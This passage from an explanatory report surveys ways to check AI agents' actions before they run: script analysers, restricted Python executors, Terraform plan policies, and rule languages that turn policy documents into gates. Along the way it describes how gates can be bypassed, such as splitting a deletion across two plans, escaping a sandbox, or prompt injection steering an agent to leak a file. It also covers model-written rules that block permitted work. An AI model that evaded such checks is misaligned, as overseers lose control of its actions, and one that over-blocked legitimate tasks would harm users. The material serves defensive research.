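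The simplest analysers look for patterns. Bandit builds a syntax tree of a Python program and runs small security tests on it, while Semgrep compares the code with rules written in a similar syntax. Either could flag every call to `os.remove`. That would show the script deletes a file, but not which one. A stricter rule might permit `os.remove` only when its argument is a quoted path inside the exports folder. It would reject this script because the argument is a variable.

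*Data-flow analysis* traces the variable back to the places its value came from:

| Variable | What the analyser can work out |
|---|---|
| `EXPORTS` | exactly `/srv/shop/exports` |
| `store` | any text at all |
| `name` | exactly `2026-11.csv` |
| `path` | the exports folder, then any text, then `2026-11.csv` |

The file can be outside the exports folder, even though the last row suggests it must be inside. If `store` is `../../backups`, the path leads up two levels and down into `/srv/backups`. If `store` is `/srv/backups`, the path leads to the same place because `os.path.join` discards everything before a part that starts with a slash. An analyser that treats the function as plain text concatenation will miss the second case. One that models it correctly must assume that the script could delete any file on the machine called `2026-11.csv`.

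*Taint analysis* is a form of data-flow analysis that uses lists of untrusted *sources* and dangerous *sinks*, and reports any value that gets from a source to a sink. Here the command line could be a source and `os.remove` a sink. CodeQL does this across functions by storing the code in a database and querying it. Fixed lists cause both false alarms and missed problems, because whether a source can be trusted depends on the application. If the shop's own scheduler always supplies the store number, a warning about this script is a false alarm.

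The agent can make the script easier to check by adding two lines after it reads the store number:

```python
if store not in {"12", "14", "17"}:
    sys.exit("Unknown store")
```

An analyser that follows conditions can now reduce `path` to three possibilities, all in the exports folder. Whether the file is actually stored there still depends on the disk, since the folder for store 14 might be a link to somewhere else. The analyser also can't determine whether the user meant November.

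Some programs give it far less to work with:

```python
module = importlib.import_module(settings["module"])
action = getattr(module, settings["action"])
action(path)
```

The first line is a *dynamic import*, which loads a module whose name is determined as the program runs. The second uses *reflection* to look up a function by name. The script reads the file's size and date if the settings file contains `os` and `stat`, but deletes the file if it contains `os` and `remove`. An analyser that overestimates what the code can do must assume that `action` could be almost any function installed on the machine, and one that underestimates it has nothing to report. Python's `exec` is even harder to analyse, because it runs text as code, and the text may not exist until the program runs.

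A gate could reject scripts that use these features. That would be impractical in a large codebase, because plugin systems and test frameworks rely on them. It's often reasonable for a short script that an agent has just written, since the model can usually call the function directly instead. Ordinary imports remain a problem because a statement like `import reports` brings in code that isn't in the script, and the gate has to analyse that code as well or accept it unchecked.

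### CodeShield and the search for insecure code

Analysers of this kind already check model-written code in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails that Meta uses for its own agents, including CodeShield, which scans code for insecure patterns as a model produces it.

According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, the scanner applies Semgrep rules and text patterns in eight programming languages and covers more than 50 types of weakness. A quick first scan takes under 100 milliseconds and is enough for about 90% of inputs. The rest go to a fuller analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds on average.

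Chennabasappa and colleagues report that CodeShield had a *precision* of 96%, meaning that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure. Its *recall* was 79%, meaning that it flagged 79% of the insecure code in the test and missed about a fifth.

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reports the same two figures for the Insecure Code Detector, the rule library that CodeShield uses. The researchers ran the detector over open-source code to find places where its rules matched. They turned each match into a prompt, either by taking the ten lines before it or by having a model describe the code as a task. Language models then answered the prompts. The researchers labelled 50 answers in each programming language by hand as secure or insecure and compared their labels with the detector's results.

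This design probably flatters the detector. Every prompt came from code that one of its rules had already matched, so the answers were likely to contain the weaknesses it knows about. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how much the choice of test can matter. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs that models had written for three benchmarks, and judged security separately from the analysers. These are the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

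| Benchmark | Share of programs that were insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |

RiskyPy includes only tasks where an analyser had flagged a model's solution, and recall on it was very high. SecEvalPlus includes many weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern in the text, and the analysers missed nearly all of them. Precision was little better than chance on two of the benchmarks. On BaxBench, which attacks each program while it runs, a flagged program was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an average one. The RiskyPy figures are the least certain, because a language model judged which programs were secure, and two human experts who labelled a sample agreed on only 66% of it.

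Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people check the security of 1,080 samples of model-written code. The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, and Semgrep rated almost the same share secure, at 60%. But Semgrep classified only 65% of the individual samples correctly. CodeQL classified about 61% correctly, roughly the same as a tool that called every sample secure.

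Sending an analyser's warnings back to the model for another try works less well for program code than for SQL, where the gates had some success with it. In all 12 of Lunghi and colleagues' comparisons on RiskyPy, feedback from an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2. Models also changed code in response to warnings that were wrong for the task. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside, which one Semgrep rule flags. In 79 of 83 cases the model removed the required setting, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. Besides delaying a program, a false warning can therefore lead the model to break working code.

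Even a perfect detector of insecure code would not be a gate against destructive code. Insecure code contains a weakness that somebody could exploit later, while destructive code does its damage when it runs. A login page that stores passwords with an outdated hash function is insecure, but running it deletes nothing. This line has no security weakness at all:

```python
shutil.rmtree("/srv/shop/orders")
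```

It deletes the whole folder, as written. Bhatt and colleagues say their detector looks for insecure practices, and point out that code alone is neither malicious nor benign. A script that encrypts somebody's home folder could protect their privacy or be part of a ransomware attack. Meta says CodeShield, together with other scanners, also helps catch malicious code from prompt injection, but the 96% and 79% figures don't measure that.

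There is little research on whether scanning a program before it runs would stop it from destroying data. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper in its category for scanning agents' code before it runs. That paper doesn't address the question. It tests whether agents write secure C and C++, and the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks.

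### Interpreters that run only listed operations

A gate can avoid much of the guessing by running the program itself, one operation at a time. Smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, does this for agents that write their actions as Python code. Its local executor parses the code into a syntax tree and runs its own routine for each node, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call. It stops with an error if it has no routine for a node, and it refuses to import any module that isn't on its list of allowed modules.

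The shop's script would fail at its first line, before changing any file, because `os` isn't on the default list. Reflection is less of an obstacle for the executor than for the analysers, because the executor has the actual function and arguments by the time it reaches a call. ShellPlan gains the same advantage by waiting until it can expand a variable.

An executor that checks operations one by one can refuse one too late. Suppose a script calls a permitted tool to clear an old price list and then tries a forbidden operation to load the new one. The executor stops the script at the second step, leaving the shop with no prices. A checker that examined the whole script before it ran would have allowed both steps or neither.

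The import list also controls less than it appears to. The executor checks the model's own code as it steps through it, but a function from an imported library runs without further checks. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, an older page of the documentation, gives the example of a seemingly harmless image-processing package that a program could use to save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. If a developer adds `os` to the list so that the agent can tidy its exports, the agent may be able to delete other files too. The security firm NCC Group, in *autonomous ai agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents codeagent usage*, advises against extending the list. It recommends limiting the model's Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and having developers write a restricted tool for each outside service.

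Python is hard to restrict this way because its objects are so closely connected that a permitted one may lead to a forbidden function. According to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* in the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, attackers could use permitted modules and functions in smolagents 1.14.0 to escape the executor and run any code on the machine.

Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Python code executors*, says the local executor "is not a security sandbox". For untrusted code, the page tells developers to use a remote executor, which runs the program in an isolated environment such as a Docker container. The local executor is still useful against mistakes, since a model that carelessly tries to delete a file will usually do so in the obvious way. A container protects only the machine outside it, so a program inside that has the password for the production database can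 still delete the orders stored there.

### Checking a plan before anything changes

Infrastructure code is easier to check. A Terraform configuration is *declarative*, meaning it describes the servers, networks and databases that should exist and leaves Terraform to work out the steps. Terraform's plan is a finite list of those steps, so Rice's theorem does not prevent checking it.

Two common policy engines for this job are Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine with its own rule language (Rego), and Sentinel, from Terraform's developer HashiCorp. In OPA's *Terraform* tutorial, a developer saves the plan to a file, converts it to JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and passes it to OPA along with the rules. Each entry in the plan gives a resource's address, its type and a list of actions.

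For the shop, a rule to protect the orders database might look like this:

```rego
package shop.terraform

protected := {"aws_db_instance.orders"}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.address in protected
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("The plan deletes %s", [rc.address])
}
```

The rule searches the planned changes for one that has a protected address and includes a deletion. If it finds one, it adds a message to `deny`, and the program that called OPA does not apply the plan.

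The line about `"delete"` needs care. Some settings can't be changed on an existing database, so Terraform replaces it with a new, empty one. HashiCorp's *Import* page for Sentinel explains that a replacement appears in the plan as two actions, in either order. A rule that looks for a list containing only `delete` would miss it:

| Planned change | Actions in the plan | Rule matching exactly `["delete"]` | The shop's rule |
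|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the database | `["delete"]` | refuses | refuses |
| Replace it, old one first | `["delete", "create"]` | allows | refuses |
| Replace it, new one first | `["create", "delete"]` | allows | refuses |
| Make it larger | `["update"]` | allows | allows |

Open Policy Agent's tutorial scores the whole plan. Deleting a server adds 10 points, deleting a group of servers adds 100, and plans that score under 30 are approved. This limits large changes that no specific rule forbids. But the example assigns points only to servers and groups of servers, so a plan that only deletes a database would score zero and pass. Giving unlisted resource types a high score by default would prevent this.

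The check also has to cover the plan that Terraform carries out. If the agent can run `terraform destroy` itself, it can bypass the check. The agent should only be able to propose changes, while a separate program makes the plan, checks it and applies that same saved plan. Terraform can also run scripts while it creates or deletes resources. The plan doesn't show what these scripts will do, so checking them is as hard as checking ordinary code.

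### What an old state file does to the rule

Terraform uses a state file to work out the plan. According to HashiCorp's *State* page, this file links each address in the configuration to a real object. If the file is out of date, the plan can be wrong, and so can a decision based on it.

Without a state file, Terraform plans to create everything again. The plan contains no deletions, so the shop's rule allows it, and someone then has to clean up the duplicates. The DataTalks.Club loss began this way, although a rule like the shop's could have stopped the later deletion of the production database.

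A more dangerous case is an old file that links a familiar address to the wrong object. Suppose that in October the shop restored a backup as a test. The state file then listed two databases:

| Address | Database in October | Database since November |
|---|---|---|
| `aws_db_instance.orders` | A (production) | B (production) |
| `aws_db_instance.restore_test` | B (test copy) | A (retired) |

In November database A failed, so the shop put B into production and swapped the two addresses in the state file. An agent working from a laptop that still has October's state file is then asked to remove the test copy. Its plan deletes `aws_db_instance.restore_test`. That address isn't protected, so the rule allows the plan, and Terraform deletes database B, which holds all the shop's orders.

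Terraform normally refreshes its state before planning, but that doesn't correct the file's wrong address for database B. A refresh reads the current settings of the objects that the file lists, and database B exists and works. A refresh can even introduce an error. In one HashiCorp tutorial, Terraform looks for a server in the wrong region and reports it as deleted, although it is still running.

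The shop can make its rule more reliable by checking the real object instead of the address. For a deletion, the plan includes the object's settings before the change. If the shop labels its production database in AWS with a tag, the rule can test that tag:

```rego
rc.change.before.tags.protected == "true"
```

Replacing the address test with this line makes the rule refuse the plan, as long as the shop moved the tag to database B in November and Terraform refreshed its state. HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options* describes a setting that skips the refresh, so the program that makes the plan should not let the agent use that setting.

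Keeping one shared state file removes most of the danger. After the DataTalks.Club loss, Grigorev moved his state file from his computer to Amazon's storage service. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, so AWS blocks deletion of the database until somebody turns the protection off. Turning it off appears in a Terraform plan as an `update`, which the shop's rule allows. The shop needs a second rule that blocks that update, or an agent could remove the protection in one plan and delete the database by some other route.

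## How are an organisation's rules turned into checks on an agent's actions?

An agent that turns off a database's deletion protection in one plan and deletes the database in another takes two steps that may each look acceptable. Many of an organisation's rules depend on earlier events in this way. Suppose the invented shop tells its assistant to "delete a customer record only after the user confirms that record", and the assistant proposes this tool call:

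```
delete_customer(customer_id = 4182)
```

A tool call is easier to check than a shell command or a script because it has a name and labelled arguments. But the call doesn't show whether the user agreed to it.

### What the call doesn't show

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe an agent sending an email, which is harmless if the agent wrote it from a public document. If the agent has also read a confidential file and a document from an outsider, the same call may be carrying out an attacker's instruction to leak the file. A gate needs the *provenance* of the email's text, a record of where it came from, to tell these cases apart. The order of events can matter too. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent may push code only after security scanners have checked every recent edit, so a scan from before the last edit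 doesn't count.

Even a gate with a complete history can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, only *safety properties* qualify. If a run breaks such a policy, some finite part of its history already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run, and $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ actions. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

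$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\tau$ is any continuation.

A gate can enforce the shop's deletion rule because an unconfirmed deletion breaks it immediately. It can't enforce a rule that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer, because an answer could still come however long the customer has waited, so the gate would never have reason to step in. A 24-hour deadline would make a violation detectable, but a gate that can only refuse actions still couldn't prevent it.

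Rules about influence are also difficult to check, because whether a confidential file affected an email depends on what the agent would have written without the file, and a single history doesn't contain that information. A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing all outside email once the agent has read both the confidential file and the outsider's document, but this will also block some harmless messages.

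### One rule in four languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. The shop's rule could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_customer_deletion
trigger
    delete_customer
check
    !user_confirmed_record
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec runs the check when the agent is about to call `delete_customer`. If the user hasn't confirmed the record, AgentSpec pauses the agent and prompts the user to allow or block the call. Other rules can stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model re-evaluate its plan.

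The rule is easy to read because the hard part is in `user_confirmed_record`, a Python function that somebody has to write. The function can examine the user's request and the agent's steps so far. If it only looks for the word "yes", a yes to deleting customer 4181 will also permit deleting customer 4182. The shop could avoid this by replacing the condition with `True`, so AgentSpec asks the user before every deletion. If the prompt shows the customer number, the user confirms that specific record, but someone who has already agreed in the chat has to agree again.

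Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the arguments of the current call. In simplified notation, the shop could write:

```
forbid delete_customer when { true }
    fallback request user inspection
```

This also asks the user before every deletion. A condition in Progent can't refer to earlier events, so the history has to enter through changes to the policy. A language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. If the user asks to delete customer 4182, the policy could instead contain:

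```
allow delete_customer when { customer_id == 4182 }
```

Progent would then refuse to delete anyone else, because it blocks every call that no rule allows.

The model that writes the updates may have read an attacker's text, so Progent doesn't simply accept them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

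Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold, to check whether an update would allow a new call. If it would, the update needs approval, which can serve as the user's confirmation. In the tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, only 6% of updates needed approval. But developers can also configure Progent to approve all such updates automatically, in which case nobody has confirmed the deletion. Shi and colleagues did this in their main tests to imitate a careless user.

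The system that Palumbo and colleagues built, FORGE, can express the whole rule. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". With some helper predicates defined elsewhere, the shop's rule might be:

```
Confirmed(a, id) :-
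    Depends(a, reply), UserSaysYes(reply),
    RepliesTo(reply, question), AsksToDelete(question, id).

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "delete_customer"),
    id = tool_arg(a, "customer_id"),
    not Confirmed(a, id).
```

An action `a` counts as confirmed for a record if it depends on a reply in which the user said yes to a question about deleting that record. FORGE links each user message to the latest message the user could see, so the rule can match the "yes" to its question. If the agent asked about customer 4181 and then tries to delete 4182, FORGE refuses the call. The weak point is `AsksToDelete`, which must find a customer number in the agent's prose. FORGE lets policy authors call text-processing functions or classifiers for this, but those can make mistakes.

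Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which helps to trace provenance through many steps. Palumbo and colleagues define a tainted event like this:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), Tainted(e2).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on such input, directly or through other events. FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on every message in the history the model received, so one untrusted document taints everything the agent writes from then on. This stricter rule is necessary for a gate when influence can't be observed directly.

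Datalog evaluation always finishes, and FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond in tests with 32 agents running at once. FORGE guarantees that the agent can't carry out an action the policy denies if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts in the graph are correct. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, would bypass it.

A more expressive policy language doesn't guarantee stricter rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote policies for τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their airline policy accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, without tying it to a particular reservation. A yes to one booking could therefore satisfy the confirmation check for another, although the other rules would still apply. Their retail policy can tie a confirmation to a specific order.

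Amazon uses Cedar, its open-source language for authorisation in general. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. A Cedar policy specifies who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions:

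```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"delete_customer",
    resource
) when {
    context.confirmed_id == context.input.customer_id
};
```

Here the shop's own program would have to record the confirmation and supply it as `confirmed_id`. If `confirmed_id` were an argument of the tool call, the model would fill it in and could approve its own request. Palumbo and colleagues group Cedar with systems that decide mainly from a person's identity, groups and permissions, and use little or no history.

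Asking the user at the moment of deletion is probably best for the shop's rule. It takes one line in AgentSpec or Progent and doesn't require a program to interpret a conversation. Too many prompts would lead people to approve without reading, but deleting a customer should be rare. A language like FORGE's is worth the effort for facts that the user can't supply when asked, such as whether a confidential file went into an email.

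### Turning a policy document into rules

An organisation with a long handbook may not have anyone who can translate it into Datalog or Cedar. The service from AWS accepts rules in plain English and generates Cedar policies from them, and FORGE can use a language model for the same job. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when a model does this translation. Their system turns a policy document into rules with five fields:

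$$r = (\text{id}, \text{type}, \text{tools}, \text{predicate}, \text{clause}).$$

For the shop, it might produce:

```
id:         SHOP-07
type:       PRECONDITION
tools:      delete_customer
predicate:  user_confirmed
clause:     "Delete a customer record only after
             the user confirms that record."
```

A `PRECONDITION` blocks the listed tools until the predicate is true. The other type, `FORBIDDEN`, blocks them while the predicate is true. If a fact is missing, a `PRECONDITION` blocks the call and a `FORBIDDEN` rule allows it, so NOMOS uses preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

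NOMOS works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model matches each clause with a condition and a set of tools. It must choose the condition from a list that people prepared for the domain, and it can only propose to "block when" that condition holds. The program then works out the rule's type. When the model could write rules freely, it sometimes reversed them and blocked the permitted case. NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps only what a majority of the runs agree on.
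3. **Resolve.** A program checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that can't work.
4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the surviving rules with their source clauses, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

No model takes part after the second pass. When the agent runs, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get permission by stating that the user has approved something. Each confirmation covers only one attempt to change data. In one recorded conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation had covered only the first. Instead of asking for another confirmation, the agent transferred the customer to a human.

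### Rules that could never work

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. It proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules, and many had defects that kept them from working properly:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for a tool that only reads data | 5 | 0 |
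| Checks an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

The candidate rules come from five runs over the same documents, so one misread clause can count several times. The five airline rules that demanded confirmation for lookups would have worked, though they would have annoyed customers. None of the candidates named a nonexistent tool, so checking only for invented tools would have caught none of these defects. After removing minority proposals and merging duplicates, NOMOS kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

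The worst defect in the retail rules came from a sensible clause that tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the only two that could authenticate anybody, so every conversation would have been stuck at the first step.

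NOMOS finds this without interpreting the clause. For each predicate $p$, a table lists the tools that can satisfy it, $\mathrm{Enable}(p)$. If a rule guards the set of tools $T$, NOMOS replaces that set with

$$T' = T \setminus \mathrm{Enable}(p).$$

This removes the two lookup tools from the rule and leaves the others blocked until one of the lookup tools has succeeded. The check covers one rule at a time, so two rules can still conflict if each blocks the tool that the other needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without an error.

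A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Six of the 91 candidate rules from this frontier model checked an argument that the tool didn't have. Another of its rules would have refused every call, because it required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run and the airline had no authentication tool.

A defective rule can also fail silently by never blocking anything. In AgentDojo, the model attached a ban on unknown recipients to an email tool. The predicate read an argument called `recipient`, but the tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the ban never applied. A check that compares the predicate's argument names with the tool's catches this, and NOMOS then switches the rule to a broader predicate that can read the tool's argument.

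Yu and colleagues tested how much the checks matter by compiling a fixed set of candidates with all the checks removed. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. With the checks on, all the rules could work. This is strong evidence for checking model-written rules mechanically before using them. The checks need no theorem prover, unlike systems such as VeriGuard that prove properties of their policy code.

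### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still block legitimate work. Under the phone company's policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests *while a bill was overdue*, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the static checks because its tools and arguments were real and its condition could be satisfied.

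NOMOS caught this by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task without a gate. It checked each recorded tool call against the new rules and counted the refusals. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore treat each pairing of a rule with a tool separately, so they can remove the bad pairing and keep the useful one.

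Replay needs no new model calls, but its results need interpretation because an agent can complete a task without every step being allowed. In the airline recordings, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings (83%) in successful conversations, mostly because the agent had made a second change after only one confirmation. Those refusals may well be correct. NOMOS flags a pairing only when the rule refuses at least 90% of such calls, so it flagged the phone company's rule, at 96%, but not this one. The phone company's rule is the only bad pairing that replay has caught so far, and Yu and colleagues set the threshold with that case in mind. A team using replay should also review the refusals from pairings below the threshold.

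Replay also can't test a rule on situations that the recordings don't contain. The airline's confirmation rule covered a tool for sending compensation certificates, but no successful conversation used that tool.

### Working rules with the wrong meaning

SHOP-07 would pass every static check in NOMOS because its tool exists and changes data, and a user can satisfy its condition. But the clause requires the user to confirm *that record*, and the predicate is only `user_confirmed`. Unless the code behind the predicate compares the record numbers, confirming the deletion of customer 4181 would also permit the deletion of customer 4182.

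Similar gaps appear in the rules that Yu and colleagues tested. One AgentDojo policy allows the agent to create a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants. The compiled rule used a predicate called `action_requested_by_user`, which for calendar events mainly looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. The rule accepted an event that an attacker had planted, because the user had asked the agent to send an email. It also refused a genuine request to "add an event", because "add" wasn't among the predicate's verbs. Another compilation of the same policy happened to use a predicate that checked the title.

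The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it also lets basic economy passengers change to a better cabin if they keep their flights. One tool handles both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocked that tool completely. In a sample of recorded refusals, this rule blocked 15 attempts, all to change only the cabin, and at least four of them were legitimate.

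Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones didn't reveal the mistake, because the person who wrote the second set had read the sentence the same way. The hand-written rules also refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused in the recordings. When Palumbo and colleagues translated the same policy for FORGE, they made the restriction apply only if the flights themselves are changing, which permits the cabin upgrade. So a person can make the same mistake as a model, and agreement between two sets of rules is weak evidence that either is right.

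Some clauses have no settled meaning that a translation into checks could preserve. The airline policy requires the customer's agreement before any action that changes a booking, but it is unclear whether a customer who agrees after the agent announces three changes has approved all three. The hand-written rules required a separate yes for each change, while a language model acting as a second judge accepted one yes for the batch. This difference accounted for 24 of their 77 disagreements. The airline has to decide which interpretation is correct, since no check on the rules can settle it.

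Small differences in wording matter too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy it gives has the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. According to AWS, automated checks can find generated policies that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. But `< 500` is a valid condition, and only a comparison with the original sentence shows that it's wrong.

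Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules from ten safety guidelines for a simulated household robot, then tested the rules on unseen tasks. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules rarely stopped a safe action but missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. These figures are uncertain because the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the recall.

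Given a vague guideline against pouring liquids where that would be unsafe, o1 banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant. Its rule about what may go on a stove did not cover a kettle full of wine. In a separate test on program code, it tended to protect only the sensitive files named in its examples. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to guess what the organisation meant by a vague guideline.

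Translating a policy into rules can also drop a clause. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. The retail rules didn't restrict where a refund could go, although the policy did. The gate can't enforce a missing clause, and a refusal log won't show that it's missing. Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement in a policy is covered by a rule, and that no rule lacks a requirement to support it. They say the translation itself carries no formal guarantee.

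The person responsible for a policy should therefore read each rule beside its clause, which is easier when the system stores them together, as NOMOS does. Reading alone may not be enough, since the author of the hand-written airline rules presumably read the policy too. Writing a few test calls for each clause, close to its boundary, would help if done before anyone sees the generated rule. One refund test should be for exactly $500. In one test of the shop's deletion rule, the user should confirm the deletion of customer 4181 and the agent should then try to delete customer 4182.

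## What can be proved about a query, program or plan before it runs?

A proof can cover every refund amount and every customer number, while a test call shows what a rule does with only one. But a proof is always relative to a *specification*, a precise statement of what must hold. Researchers have tried to prove such statements about SQL queries, a gate's code and an agent's whole plan.

### A contract for one deletion

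Suppose that the invented shop gives its agent this function instead of direct access to the `orders` table:

```python
def delete_order(id):
    order = get_order(id)
    if order.status == "test":
        remove(id)
```

The shop wants to be sure that no call can delete a real order, so it writes a contract for the function. The *precondition*, which must be true before the function runs, is that the order exists. The *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards, is that every order whose status isn't "test" is still in the table.

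A *Hoare triple*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published the idea in 1969, combines the contract with the program:

$$\{P\}\; c\; \{Q\}$$

It means that if $P$ holds before program $c$ runs, $Q$ holds when $c$ finishes. Let $D$ be the set of orders before the call, $D'$ the set afterwards and $s(x)$ the status of order $x$ before the call. The shop's contract is then

$$P:\; id \in D \qquad\qquad Q:\; \forall x \in D:\; s(x) \neq \text{test} \Rightarrow x \in D'.$$

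A verifier doesn't run the function. It follows both branches of the `if` and works out what each does to the table:

| Branch | Condition | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| The function calls `remove` | $s(id) = \text{test}$ | $D' = D \setminus \{id\}$ |
| The function does nothing | $s(id) \neq \text{test}$ | $D' = D$ |

The effect of `remove` comes from that function's own contract, which the shop also has to supply. The verifier joins all this into one formula, the *verification condition*:

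$$id \in D \,\wedge\, \big[(s(id) = \text{test} \wedge D' = D \setminus \{id\}) \vee (s(id) \neq \text{test} \wedge D' = D)\big] \;\Rightarrow\; Q$$

A solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies, then searches for a case that makes the formula false. Such a case would need an order that was in the table, isn't a test order and has disappeared. If the function did nothing, no order has disappeared, and if it called `remove`, only order $id$ has disappeared, and that was a test order. The solver therefore finds no such case, which proves the postcondition for every possible table and every order number.

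If the programmer had forgotten the `if`, the solver would find a *counterexample*, such as a table with a single paid order, number 7, and a call to delete that order. A person or a model can use the counterexample to repair the code.

The verifier can't determine how many times a loop will run, so someone has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For a function that works through a list of orders, the invariant could be that every real order is still in the table. Even with an invariant, the verifier will fail to prove some correct programs because of Rice's theorem.

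### Sending the proof along with the code

Checking a proof is quick, though finding one can be slow. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses this difference to let a computer run programs from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. Both sides compute the verification condition from the program, so the recipient knows that the proof applies to the program that arrived. Once a small validator has checked the proof, the program can run at full speed without further checks. Altering the program in transit usually makes validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

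The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender, which makes the method attractive for anything a language model wrote. *SeQLean* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether two SQL queries are equivalent. If its ordinary prover can't decide, a language model proposes either a proof or a small database on which the queries give different answers. The proof assistant Lean checks the proposal, and the tool discards it if the check fails. A SQL firewall could use such proofs to accept a new query that is equivalent to an approved one but worded differently. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes something similar for agents. An agent would attach a short certificate to an action so that a verifier could check it without repeating the agent's work.

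### Whether permitted data determines the answer

*Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a solver to enforce access control on queries that read data. It is a proxy between a web application and its database. An administrator defines *views*, which are queries whose results a user may see. The application can still query the underlying tables, but Blockaid allows a query only if the views are enough to determine its answer.

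One of their examples is a calendar application. In a version with two tables, `events` holds each event's number and title, and `attendances` records who attends which event. User 2 may see the results of these views:

```sql
-- the user's own attendance records
SELECT * FROM attendances WHERE user_id = 2;

-- the events that the user attends
SELECT e.* FROM events e
JOIN attendances a ON a.event_id = e.event_id
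WHERE a.user_id = 2;
```

The application then asks for the title of event 5:

```sql
SELECT title FROM events WHERE event_id = 5;
```

The solver looks for two possible databases that are identical as far as the views show but give different answers to the query. It can find a pair like this:

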